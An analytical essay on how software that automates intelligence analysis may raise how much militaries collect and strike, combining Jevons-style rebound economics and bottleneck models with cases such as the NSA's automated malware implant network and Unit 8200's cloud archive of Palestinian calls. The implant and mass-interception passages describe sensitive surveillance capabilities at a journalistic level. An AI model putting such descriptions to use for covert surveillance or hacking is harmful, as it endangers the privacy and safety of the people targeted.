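# How automating analysis expands what militaries collect and choose to act on

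## Collection, analysis, targeting and the rebound effect

Military intelligence involves gathering information about an adversary and turning it into judgements a commander can use. For most of the twentieth century, people did the second part by hand, listening to recordings, translating them, and comparing photographs of the same airfield from different days. Software now does a growing share of this work. A military might respond by employing fewer analysts, or by finding more to look at and more to strike. Armed forces have been automating parts of the work since at least the late 1960s, so their experience can be used to test which happens, though much of the record is secret.

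### From an intercepted call to a raid

Suppose a man in an insurgent-held town phones a friend to say that a lorry will reach a certain farmhouse, and soldiers later raid the farmhouse. The call is hypothetical, but the offices and procedures it passes through are mostly those of the United States.

Collection is the gathering of raw intelligence such as intercepted calls, phone records, video and images. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a short guide for members of Congress, describes deciding where to point the equipment as the job of collection managers, who match antennas, aircraft and satellites to the questions commanders want answered. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* calls the same activity "direction" and puts it first in a cycle of four steps, before collection, processing and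 dissemination. An intercepted call is signals intelligence, meaning intelligence from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) collects much of it. The equipment picks up what the callers said as well as metadata about which numbers were connected, when, and roughly where the callers were. Collection was rarely the slow step, since an antenna can take in far more speech than any staff can listen to.

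The recording then has to become text that an analyst can read. Linguists used to do this by ear, and a message could stop being useful before they translated it. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted one speaker saying "The match begins tomorrow" and another saying "Tomorrow is zero hour". CNN (2002) reported that the NSA did not translate them until 12 September, the day after the attacks. The delay was in translation, although faster translation might have changed nothing because neither phrase named a target.

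The next step is analysis, which turns raw intelligence into a usable judgement. In this case, the analyst might conclude that the farmhouse is an arms store rather than a farm waiting for fertiliser. The analyst looks up whom else the caller has rung and requests pictures of the building, perhaps from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery. Each check takes time, and most calls turn out to have no military interest.

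If the judgement holds up, someone puts the farmhouse forward as a candidate target, a step called nomination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), an American manual on targeting, assigns this job to the component commands, such as the air component of a larger force. Staff open an electronic folder on the building and add intelligence, planning and legal information until the entry meets the standard for a list of candidates.

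Under the manual, people then review the nomination in two ways before anyone approves or rejects it. In vetting, the intelligence agencies give an opinion on whether the building is what the nominating staff think it is. In validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A military lawyer advises the commander on targeting decisions generally. Validation applies to every candidate, but vetting is optional, and its findings do not bind the commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting everything because it "significantly strains" the agencies' capacity and draws analysts away from the targets that are easiest to get wrong. Expert review was therefore already scarce in the ordinary American procedure of 2018.

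In the last stage, action, the commander approves a prioritised list and assigns forces to it. A draft list can hold more targets than the force can engage, so the limit may be the number of aircraft and soldiers available. A farmhouse where a lorry is expected tonight would probably not go through every stage in order. The manual provides a quicker procedure, dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up during the current day's operations.

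The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target to approving it, striking it and assessing the result. The process repeats because a raid yields telephones and papers, which give analysts new numbers to look up. An army that raids more therefore creates more work for its own analysts. American special operations forces in Iraq organised themselves around this loop, under the label "find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze". Before they did, The Wilson Quarterly (2011) recounts, units in Fallujah and Tikrit could wait days for crucial intelligence, partly because a few antennas on a trailer could not pass classified material quickly.

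### What decision-support systems do

A decision-support system is software that fuses data and recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to people. Wood, Robbins and colleagues write in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that militaries have had such systems since the 1970s. The early ones followed complex decision trees that programmers wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data.

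Such software could be used at nearly every step in the farmhouse case. It could transcribe and translate the call. The company Primer markets a product that it says removes music and other noise from intercepted audio, translates the Russian speech and summarises it. Other software could fuse the feeds, putting the call, the caller's earlier movements and a satellite image on one screen. An object detector could pick out the lorry in drone video. A ranking program could place the farmhouse above or below other candidates, and another tool could estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to civilians and their property that a given weapon would probably cause. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026), from the London think tank RUSI, lists fusion, detection, damage estimates and assessment after a strike among the AI-assisted tasks in American targeting.

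Wood and colleagues separate software that processes intelligence from software that nominates targets. Both can make the same mistake, but a nomination presents a person or a building as something to attack. Wood and colleagues fear that this lets people hand over the gravest part of the work to software while formally keeping the decision. Operators working from a ranked list look hardest at the top, so the ranking also affects which possible targets get any human attention.

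Autonomous weapons differ from decision-support systems, although the two overlap. Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, compare how an error leads to harm in each. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Which category a system falls into can depend on a setting. In manual mode, the American Patriot missile system selects a target and an operator decides whether to engage it, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself.

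Autonomous weapons have had most of the scholarly attention, but armed forces have so far used AI chiefly to process data. King (2024) makes this argument in *Digital Targeting* from two cases. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI-processed data in 2022 to help Ukraine find Russian targets, and the British Army used data to direct mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020. Weapons with some autonomy have arrived since King's cases end in 2022. For example, Ukrainian firms sell modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut the link to its pilot. But the tasks that RUSI lists for the Iran war of 2026 are still mostly data processing. Such software can affect how much militaries collect and act on because it saves the labour of the people who turn intercepted signals and other data into targets.

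### Coal and the rebound effect

In the 1860s, members of the House of Commons asked whether Britain might lose its industrial lead by running out of coal, as *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) recounts. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons rejected the common reply that better engines and furnaces would make the coal last: "It is the very economy of its use which leads to its extensive consumption."

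The rebound effect works through the price of the product. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and investors build more furnaces. Iron gets cheaper, buyers want more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third, while the total used in ironmaking rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

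Two of Jevons's other examples come closer to intelligence work. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too costly to run, and so, Jevons observed, it "consumed no coal". Similarly, an intercepted call that nobody has time to translate starts to take up analysts' time only once translation takes little effort. Jevons also held that seamstresses had often gained from the sewing machine, since demand for their more productive labour grew.

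Jevons also recognized limits to his argument. He thought households that burned less coal in their grates would not find new uses for what they saved, and most of it would stay in the ground for later generations. Greater efficiency also did not always raise consumption within the same industry; sometimes the increase came through other trades that cheap iron had stimulated. In the twentieth century, John Maynard Keynes judged the case as a whole overstated.

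Economists call the part of an expected saving that is lost when people do more of an activity because it takes fewer resources the rebound effect. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total use of the resource rises, which is called backfire. For example, an intelligence unit that spends 100 hours a week reading 100 intercepts could expect to save 50 hours with software that halves the time each one takes. If the unit then reads 150 intercepts a week, it spends 75 hours and saves only 25, so the rebound is 50 percent. If it reads 250, the rebound is 150 percent and the software has backfired, because the unit now spends 125 hours a week instead of 100.

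In the milder of these two cases, the unit needs fewer analyst hours but reads 50% more intercepts. Automation can therefore be a reason to worry about surveillance or strikes even without backfire in Jevons's sense, because a military can cut its analytical staff and collect more in the same year.

The analogy with coal is imperfect in one respect, because Jevons's argument depends on a market in which prices fall and customers respond. A military's use of spare analytical capacity depends instead on its budget, its orders, how many aircraft it has and how many targets its commanders believe exist. A headquarters with a long backlog of unread intercepts resembles the Scottish iron trade, since it has a use for more analysis. One that has already found every radar it meant to destroy is closer to Jevons's householder, who is warm enough and doesn't need to burn more coal.

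### More data, more strikes and the same reviewers

The argument implies that when analysis takes less effort, agencies gather and keep more information because machines can sort it. It separately implies that the number of consequential actions rises, including raids, strikes and the nominations that lead to them.

Automating analysis may increase what a military collects without increasing what it acts on, or the reverse. An agency may store ten times as many phone records and order no additional raids, because it lacks the soldiers or because the records are of little use. A military may also strike far more often using data it already held. An increase in strikes has more serious consequences than an increase in collection, but it is harder to attribute to automation because strikes also rise when a war gets more intense. RUSI, for instance, cites claims that American forces struck over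 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, and considers that widespread AI seems to have made that pace possible. The figure is consistent with automation increasing strikes, but it is not enough on its own to separate the effect of the software from that of a large air force opening a planned campaign.

If the second claim is even partly right, it creates a problem for review. Software can multiply target nominations in an afternoon, but the trained officers and lawyers who check them have a fixed number of hours. A board that spends half an hour on each of ten nominations works for five hours. If it receives a hundred nominations and still has five hours, it can spend only three minutes on each. Otherwise the queue grows, and a commander in the middle of a war has little patience for delays.

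Legal compliance depends on what people do in those minutes. International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, including whom and what a force may attack, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the people using a system must comply with this law because the system cannot. Yet people in a hurry may rely more on the machine. Blanchard and Bruun connect this with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and warn that people can end up passively approving recommendations. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), from the Dutch think tank HCSS, raises a concern about the preset figures for expected civilian deaths that militaries already use when they judge whether an attack is proportionate. The speed and scale of decision-support systems could give these figures more influence than they deserve.

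Staff could use some of the time that software saves to review their work. A system that flags the relevant material spares its user from reading everything, which Blanchard and Bruun see as an opportunity for higher-order thinking. The ICRC accepts that such tools may help to reduce civilian harm if they are properly designed and used. An officer with a spare hour can re-examine a building already assessed or start on the next one. The choice probably depends less on the software than on how many targets the commander expects from the staff that day.

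## How cheaper analysis can raise total activity

An organisation whose analysis becomes cheaper faces the same choice as the officer with a spare hour. Economists describe its response with the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which volume rises when the cost of each item falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity is the same at every cost, then

V = V0 × (c/c0)^(−e)

Here V0 and c0 are the volume and unit cost before the change, V and c are their values afterwards, and e is the elasticity as a positive number. The unit described earlier halved its time per intercept and then read 150 intercepts a week instead of 100, which gives an elasticity of about 0.58.

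### A tenfold fall in cost

Suppose an agency processes 1,000 items a month at $100 each, and software cuts the cost to $10. If the agency still processed 1,000 items, its monthly spending would fall from $100,000 to $10,000. The table shows what happens at other elasticities.

| Elasticity | Items a month | Monthly spending | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 | 0% |
| 0.5 | about 3,160 | about $31,600 | about 24% |
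| 1 | 10,000 | $100,000 | 100% |
| 1.3 | about 19,950 | about $199,500 | about 211% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the agency processes more than three times as many items and still cuts its bill by about two-thirds. It spends $21,600 more than the original 1,000 items would have cost at the lower price, which is 24 percent of the $90,000 it expected to save. At an elasticity of 1, the extra volume cancels the whole saving. At 1.3, spending roughly doubles from its original level, the kind of backfire Jevons described in the Scottish iron trade.

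Energy economists often treat the elasticity as the rebound, so an elasticity of 0.5 means a rebound of 50 percent. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) point out in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* that this conversion applies to an improvement "on the margin", meaning a small one. For a large improvement, the rebound is (r^e − 1)/(r − 1), where r is the old cost divided by the new one and e is the elasticity. When r is 10 and e is 0.5, the rebound is 24 percent.

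More analysis means more work for the people who oversee it, whether or not total spending rises. Suppose one item in ten leads to a nomination and a lawyer spends half an hour reviewing each nomination. Before the software arrived, the agency produced 100 nominations a month, which took 50 hours to review. With an elasticity of 0.5, it produces about 316, which take 158 hours. Spending on analysis would fall sharply while the lawyers' workload tripled. Any elasticity above zero increases the review load, but spending rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

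This example ignores the cost of review. If every item also needs $20 of human checking that the software doesn't reduce, the full cost falls only from $120 to $30. That is a fourfold drop, and with the same elasticity volume doubles instead of tripling. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on cheap machine evaluation, predicts that organisations will evaluate more if there is substantial latent demand and if "complementary costs do not dominate". Careful review is one of those costs, so it slows the expansion a little as well as catching errors. If the agency cut its checking to $5 an item, the full cost would fall eightfold and volume would rise to about 2.8 times its old level.

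### Why the response varies

The elasticity of demand depends on how many more uses would become worthwhile at a lower price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, traces the idea to the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who wrote in 1844 that cheaper stone would benefit people who already built with it and would also be put to new uses, such as paving roads. If many potential uses are worth just under the current price, demand responds strongly to a price cut. Once buyers have met most of their needs, further cuts increase demand little.

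Bessen tested this on cotton cloth, steel and cars in the United States. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills took on more workers. Demand later became satiated. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Employment in all three industries rose for decades and then fell.

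A constant elasticity is therefore a simplification that may hold only for a while. Dupuit's reasoning also suggests that the additional work would be on lower-priority subjects. Scarce analysts spend their hours on senior commanders and missile launchers, but when analysis takes less labor, it becomes worth opening a file on a junior fighter or a storage shed.

### The slowest step

The elasticity model assumes that a military can have as much of an activity as it is willing to pay for. But a target has to pass through several stages, and the slowest of them, the bottleneck, sets the output of the whole:

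output = min(collection, analysis, review, strike capacity)

Suppose a force can collect enough material on 500 possible targets a day, analyse 50, review 120 and strike 200. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the reviewers approve everything they see. The force then strikes 50 targets a day because its analysts cannot supply more, and buying more aircraft would not raise that number.

Now software raises analysis twentyfold, to 1,000 targets a day. Strikes rise only from 50 to 120 a day, because review has become the bottleneck. To reach 200, the limit set by its aircraft, the force could hire two-thirds more reviewers or, with the same staff, cut the time per review by 40 percent. If the reviewers work a combined 60 hours a day, that cut would shorten each review from 30 minutes to 18.

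*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted programming, applies the same principle to checking code. The principle, which the paper credits to the management theorist Eliyahu Goldratt, is that speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck does not raise the system's output. Programming is a useful comparison because online platforms record each stage of the work, and nobody has published similar records for targeting.

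Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The full set of tools raised the number of commits, which are small recorded changes to code, by 180 percent. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50 percent, and the number of finished releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the human work those stages still require. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, unlike the elasticity of demand, and it is zero in the strict bottleneck formula. At 0.25, extra code makes up only slightly for missing human effort.

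*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a second study, shows how human review can weaken as output rises. It examined a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many proposals, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

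In the bottleneck formula, then, review capacity is less fixed than aircraft capacity. An impatient commander cannot get 300 sorties from a force that can fly only 200, but reviewers who normally handle 120 cases can get through 200 if someone accepts shallower checks. No one could tell from the output figures alone that the checks had become shallower. Thinner review at the software company did no visible damage, since the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps some of the earlier checking had been unnecessary, or the automated reviewers caught what people missed. A company can also withdraw a faulty change the next morning, which a military cannot do with an air strike.

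### Data and judgement as complements

Two goods are complements when people use them together, like bread and butter, so a lower price for bread raises demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) apply this idea to war in *Prediction and Judgment*. They treat machine learning as an inexpensive form of prediction, meaning filling in missing information, and argue that it makes two complements, good data and clear judgement, more valuable.

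Goldfarb and Lindsay use "judgement" to mean deciding what matters and what a given outcome is worth. Intelligence staff also use the word for an analyst's conclusion about a building. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme, the conclusion that a building is probably an arms store is a prediction, while deciding whether destroying it is worth the danger to the family next door is a judgement.

The argument about data also applies to collection, which cheaper analysis can increase before it leads to any additional raids. A recording that nobody has time to hear is worth little, so an agency has little reason to store it for long. Once software can transcribe and search recordings cheaply, each one might answer a future question, and the agency has more reason to keep it and to put up another antenna.

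Judgement is harder to expand. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), Goldfarb and Lindsay describe how militaries first mechanised movement and firepower, then digitised the gathering of information, and are now automating its interpretation. Each change strained other parts of the decision process, which often needed more human labour as a result. Precision weapons, for instance, allowed smaller forces but required more complex command. They expect AI to have the same effect, with headquarters needing more people who can guide and audit the machines.

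Goldfarb and Lindsay allow one large exception. If a commander can state in advance exactly which conditions call for which action, one judgement can cover many cases and the organisation can automate the decision. They think this works best in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. They warn of targeting errors where the goal is clear but the data are poor.

The exception weakens their reassuring conclusion that AI makes people more important in war. Judgement can become more valuable without becoming more plentiful. A force short of reviewers has a strong incentive to decide once and apply the answer widely, for example by setting a standard figure for acceptable civilian deaths. This removes the bottleneck by moving the judgement to an earlier stage, when the person making it cannot consider the particular house or the family next door.

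### When activity should not rise

Automating analysis can cause little rebound when the targets are a fixed set, such as an enemy's known radars. But the commander can expand that set, and may be tempted to add the radar crews' barracks when analysts have spare time.

Cheaper analysis also adds little activity when demand is already satisfied. At Bessen's 1995 elasticity for cotton, a tenfold fall in price would raise consumption by less than 5 percent. Similarly, faster software would mostly save labour for a unit that already reads every relevant intercept within the hour.

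Munitions may also run short. If the force in the bottleneck example receives only 40 missiles a day, it strikes 40 targets with or without the software. With the software, though, commanders can choose the best 40 from 120 reviewed candidates instead of from 50. The remaining candidates can go into a target bank, a stock of targets already developed and ready to strike. Reviewers then have more than twice as much to read, although the number of strikes hasn't changed.

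The two models can give very different predictions for expensive weapons. If each strike uses a $100,000 missile, cutting the cost of analysis from $100 to $10 lowers the total cost by less than 0.1 percent, so the elasticity model predicts almost no additional strikes. The bottleneck model predicts more than twice as many strikes, provided that missiles and aircraft had been idle for lack of targets. For a force with plenty of missiles and too few analysts, the bottleneck model is more believable, because analysts' time is the scarce resource and is worth more than it costs. Once missiles run low, their price and replacement time matter much more.

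### Measured rebounds

Rebound has been measured most in energy use. Gillingham and colleagues selected studies with relatively strong methods and found that most elasticities for petrol, driving and household electricity lay between 0.05 and 0.40. For small improvements, that implies a direct rebound of 5 to 40 percent, with most studies between 5 and 25 percent. They found little support for backfire in the research as a whole, although they describe the evidence on whole economies as limited.

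Estimates for whole economies are higher because they include what people do with the money they save and how prices adjust elsewhere. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies and concluded that these effects may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. The results depend heavily on where the modeller draws the boundary. When researchers simulated a 5 percent efficiency gain across all production sectors, the rebound in electricity use was 27 percent for the United Kingdom and 131 percent for Scotland. Brockway and colleagues attributed most of the gap to trade, since Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales. Similarly, if an intelligence agency supplies several commands, much of the growth from its cheaper analysis may appear in other organisations' operations.

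Computing is closer to military analysis. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) give a preliminary estimate of just above 1 for the short-run elasticity of demand for language models, which they interpret as leaving limited scope for a Jevons effect. For cloud computing, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for 2013 and later estimates of 0.63 to 0.94 and about 0.5. The decline would fit Bessen's account of demand becoming saturated, but it may only reflect differences in the studies' methods and settings.

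Even the low estimates from energy research would matter for oversight if they also applied to military analysis. If unit cost fell tenfold, an elasticity of 0.05 would raise the volume of analysis by about 12 percent, and an elasticity of 0.40 would raise it to two and a half times as much.

There are good reasons not to rely on such a calculation. Researchers mostly estimated the energy elasticities from fairly small price changes, and Bessen's results show that an elasticity can change greatly when prices fall a long way. Gillingham and colleagues caution against applying estimates even from one country to another. In war, unlike in household energy use, an enemy also responds. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a capable opponent to change the problem once a machine becomes good at solving it, for instance by feeding it false data. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, adds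 that commercial AI succeeds in institutional conditions that may be absent in war. A system that works well in an office may therefore save a headquarters less labour than its supplier promised, which would also leave a smaller saving for a rebound to offset.

New software usually changes more than the cost of analysis. A programme in Mexico helped households replace old appliances with efficient ones. Households that got a new refrigerator used only 7 percent less electricity, and those that got a new air conditioner used more. Gillingham and colleagues suggest that the new machines may have been larger or quieter, and that the programme's subsidies gave people more to spend. Targeting software likewise tends to come with faster data links and new sensors, so a military's activity could rise more than it would from cheaper analysis alone.

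### Four tests for the historical cases

No one has measured an elasticity for target nominations, so the evidence has to come from particular wars. Tests of timing, staffing, target value and rival causes can help separate the effect of automation from everything else that happens in a war.

Software cannot have caused a rise in activity that began before it was in use. The relevant date is when staff started relying on it, which may be well after the announcement. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, output barely moved when the chief technology officer set the target. It rose by about 12 percent when each developer began using AI and kept rising as they gained experience. Longer delays, however, leave more time for other causes to affect activity.

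When the volume of analysis is secret, outsiders can still learn something about it from staff numbers. If software lets analysts process each item ten times faster, the same number of analysts can process ten times as many items. If the agency dismisses half of them, the rest can still process five times as many as before, so a cut in staff does not rule out a large expansion. Only a cut of nine-tenths would show that the agency had used the entire gain to save labour. The staff count should include people who moved to other tasks, because an agency may reassign its translators as data managers or reviewers.

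If cheaper analysis drives the growth, Dupuit's reasoning implies that the new targets should be worth less on average than the old ones. A shift from commanders to ordinary fighters, or from weapons depots to private houses, could be evidence of this. If strikes rise because the enemy has launched an offensive, the additional targets should be of the familiar kinds. Testing this requires knowing how much the force valued a target at the time, which armies seldom publish.

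The hardest task is to work out what would have happened without the software. He and colleagues used 113 developers who never adopted AI to estimate the trend that everyone at the company shared. In a war there is rarely such a good comparison group, although a unit or theatre that went without the system may serve as a rough one. Otherwise one has to examine what else changed during the period, such as reinforcements, new weapons, different orders or an enemy who has moved into the cities. Looser rules of engagement deserve particular suspicion, because even without the software they can raise the number of strikes while lowering the value of the average target.

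## What agencies collect once machines can sort it

These tests are easier to apply to collection than to strikes because leaked budgets and planning papers contain counts of what agencies gathered. Easier search should make the most difference to recordings of strangers' calls, which an agency can use only if it can find them once a caller becomes relevant.

Suppose an agency has a million five-minute recordings, and ten of them contain something useful. Listening to everything would take about 83,000 hours, a year's work for some forty analysts. If a keyword search cuts the million down to 200 candidates, one analyst can listen to them all in about 17 hours, or two to three days. The search doesn't have to be very good, because even if it misses half of the useful recordings, the agency still gets five of them. The agency also has to keep the other 999,800 recordings, because nobody can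 know which ones a future search will pick out.

The NSA gained the ability to search speech by machine in the 2000s. It had always eavesdropped on international calls, but people had to listen to them, so it could monitor only a tiny share. The journalist Dan Froomkin concluded this from leaked documents, and Common Dreams (2015) summarised his findings. In 2004 the agency introduced RHINEHART, which let analysts search vast amounts of recorded speech by keyword, according to ZNetwork's *The Computers Are Listening*. Neither account gives the number of recordings the NSA kept before and after, so they support the idea that automation expands collection but don't show by how much. Better figures exist for collection by hacking computers.

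### The NSA's implants

An implant is malware that an agency leaves in someone else's computer or router, where it can copy files, log keystrokes or switch on a microphone. An NSA unit called Tailored Access Operations planted and ran the agency's implants. The Intercept's *How the NSA Plans to Infect ‘Millions’ of Computers with Malware*, a March 2014 article based on files from the former contractor Edward Snowden, reports that the NSA's network had only 100 to 150 implants in 2004. The agency reserved them for targets it could not reach with ordinary wiretaps.

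According to an NSA planning document with the same figure, the unit wanted to use a larger operations floor to increase its operations from 20–25 a day to over 100, and its active implants from 100–150 to thousands. The planners expected some implants to send their data back automatically, but they also counted on having more staff.

In an internal presentation from August 2009, the NSA identified its own operators as the bottleneck: "Human 'drivers' limit ability for large-scale exploitation". The agency responded with TURBINE, a system that controlled implants in groups instead of one at a time. A user could ask for everything about a particular application without knowing where the infected machine kept the files, and TURBINE would configure the implant and collect the data. TURBINE could also start an infection by sending malicious data to a target's computer within a fraction of a second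 after the agency's sensors detected the target visiting a suitable website.

The NSA slide *Automation* lists "industrial-scale exploitation" among the system's benefits and claims that it "liberates operators for higher-order tasks". The NSA therefore expected to save labour while expanding exploitation. Another document gives the intended scale as "potentially millions of implants".

The network grew, but to nowhere near millions. The 2008 and 2011 figures below come from a 2013 Washington Post report, which the Daily Herald carried as *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*. The staff numbers and the 2013 goals come from an NSA budget request, *Computer Network Operations GENIE*. GENIE was the project that paid for the implants.

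| Year | Implants | In full use | GENIE staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 100–150 | not known | not known |
| 2008 | 21,252 | not known | not known |
| 2011 | 68,975 | 8,448 | 1,566 |
| 2013 (goal) | 85,000–96,000 | 9,000–10,000 | 1,870 |

TURBINE came too late to explain the first part of this growth. It had been running in some form since at least July 2010, but the network had already passed 21,000 implants by 2008. Simpler automation may have helped earlier, since planners in 2004 already had implants that reported back without an operator. The 2004 figure may also count only implants that someone was actively managing, in which case it is fairer to compare it with the 8,448 in full use in 2011. By that measure, the number still grew more than fiftyfold.

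GENIE had a staff of 1,566 in 2011, according to the budget document, and the NSA requested 1,870 for 2013, an increase of 19 percent. The Washington Post article mistakenly pairs the 2013 request with the 8,448 implants in full use in 2011. The NSA planned to increase the number of implants in full use by between 7 and 18 percent over the same two years, assuming that the newspaper's "full use" means the budget's "active accesses." Each employee would then have accounted for about five such implants in both years. If TURBINE had removed the human limit, that ratio should have risen. However, many of the staff built tools or handled equipment, and the budget may have come too early to reflect what the new system could do.

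In the meantime, the NSA kept planting implants that it could not fully use. In 2011, this was true of about seven in eight. An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an agency might still want such an implant because it can work like a window left unlocked for a later visit. As with the storage of strangers' phone calls, the agency gains access first and decides afterwards whether it needs that access, which makes more sense if it expects machines to do the work later.

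The evidence on target value is mixed. The NSA had once reserved implants for a few hundred difficult targets, but by the early 2010s one of its hackers was writing on an internal message board about breaking into the computers of people who ran foreign telephone and internet networks. These administrators were "a means to an end", useful because their access led to other people. That fits the prediction that agencies will pursue less important targets as the work takes less effort. But the 2013 budget set a target of 750 to 800 implants cited in intelligence reports, up 25 percent in a year, while the total number of implants was to rise by 13 percent. The share of implants cited was therefore supposed to rise, though it would stay below one in a hundred.

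In the same years, Tailored Access Operations recruited hackers and wrote new malware, and GENIE's annual budget reached $652 million. Encryption gave the agency a reason to hack more computers, since an implant can read a message before its sender encrypts it. Automation probably let the network grow larger than its operators could have managed by hand, but the published figures don't show how much of the growth was due to automation and how much to money and recruitment.

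In a statement reproduced in Dark Reading's *Latest Snowden leaks show details of NSA TURBINE operation* (2014), the NSA called reports that it had infected millions of computers inaccurate and reports of indiscriminate hacking "simply false". It said it used its capabilities only for lawful foreign intelligence. The Intercept (2014) replied that it had never reported millions of infections, only a system that the NSA had designed to handle that many, and put the actual number at 85,000 to 100,000. The NSA's statement does not dispute the lower number or address the agency's own complaint that people were limiting the scale of its operations.

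### Unit 8200's archive of phone calls

Israel's Unit 8200, a military signals-intelligence unit comparable to the NSA, set out to keep the calls of nearly a whole population. Israel controls the Palestinian telecommunications infrastructure and has long been able to intercept calls in the West Bank and Gaza, but the unit could not store them all on its own servers. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published in August 2025, those servers had room for the calls of tens of thousands of people whom the unit defined as suspects, and officers had to choose them in advance.

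In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and asked for a separate area within Azure, the company's cloud service. The resulting system began operating in 2022. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, from the same joint investigation, reports that the unit typically keeps calls for about a month but can keep them longer. If the unit becomes interested in someone today, an officer can listen to what that person said last week.

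"A million calls an hour", the phrase in The Guardian's headline, was a slogan inside the unit. For a population of roughly five million, that would be nearly five calls per person per day, so the ambition was to keep practically everything. The amount the unit actually stored is less clear. According to leaked Microsoft files, the company's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. At a million calls an hour, a month of calls would fill that space only if they averaged about 17 minutes each. The total therefore probably includes calls kept for longer than a month or, as The Guardian says is possible, data from other military units.

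The timing fits the argument about automated analysis better here than in the NSA's case, because the unit was already using software to sort a whole population's messages before it began storing a whole population's calls. After a wave of stabbings and car attacks in 2015, many by teenagers unknown to the security services, Sariel began a project that one officer described as "tracking everyone, all the time". One of its products, "noisy message", scanned text messages between Palestinians in the West Bank and gave each one a risk rating.

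However, one source told +972 Magazine that moving the data to Microsoft was significantly more expensive than buying servers would have been. Sariel, the unit's commander, got a large budget by presenting the cloud as the answer to the army's problems with the Palestinians. The unit seems to have paid more because he believed that software could make use of the data. An economist would call this an increase in demand for storage rather than a response to falling prices, and it depended on Sariel's enthusiasm as well as on the technology.

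Expanding surveillance from tens of thousands of suspects to millions of people added calls that were, on average, much less likely to matter. Another source who worked on Sariel's project said that "suddenly the entire public was our enemy". Several sources insisted that the archive had prevented attacks and saved Israeli lives. It did not prevent the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, after which critics accused Sariel of neglecting older intelligence methods in favour of exciting technology.

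Three sources from the unit said that officers had used the archive to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. One said that when officers planned to strike a person in a crowded area, they examined calls by people nearby. The Guardian does not say why. Such a search could help locate the target, or it could show how many civilians were close by, which would be a use of automated analysis for review. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft curbs some services to Israel over mass Gaza surveillance* reports that the military also transcribed and translated the intercepts and checked them against its own AI targeting systems, which include Gospel and Lavender. None of these accounts gives the number of strikes that would not have happened without the archive.

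The sources said the army used stored calls in the West Bank to justify arrests. When it wanted to arrest someone and lacked a good reason, one said, the calls were "where they find the excuse". If an agency holds enough of anyone's conversations, it can probably find something incriminating in them. Such an archive can therefore lead to more arrests even if it reveals no additional threats.

### Training a language model on intercepts

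An agency may also want ordinary conversations that no officer will ever look up, to train a language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, from March 2025, reports that Unit 8200 was training a large language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. One source put the training material at 100 billion words of Arabic. Commercial models at the time could handle the formal Arabic of newspapers but not the dialects people speak on the phone, and transcripts of those dialects are scarce online.

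A security source gave the example of someone calling to say they are waiting outside a school. Such a call has no intelligence value, but "for a model like this, it's gold". In the example of the million recordings, 999,990 were worth keeping only because the other ten might be hidden among them. If the agency is training a model, those recordings are useful in themselves, so it has a reason to collect from people it has no other interest in. That reason may not last, because a model that has learned the dialect gains less and less from each additional call.

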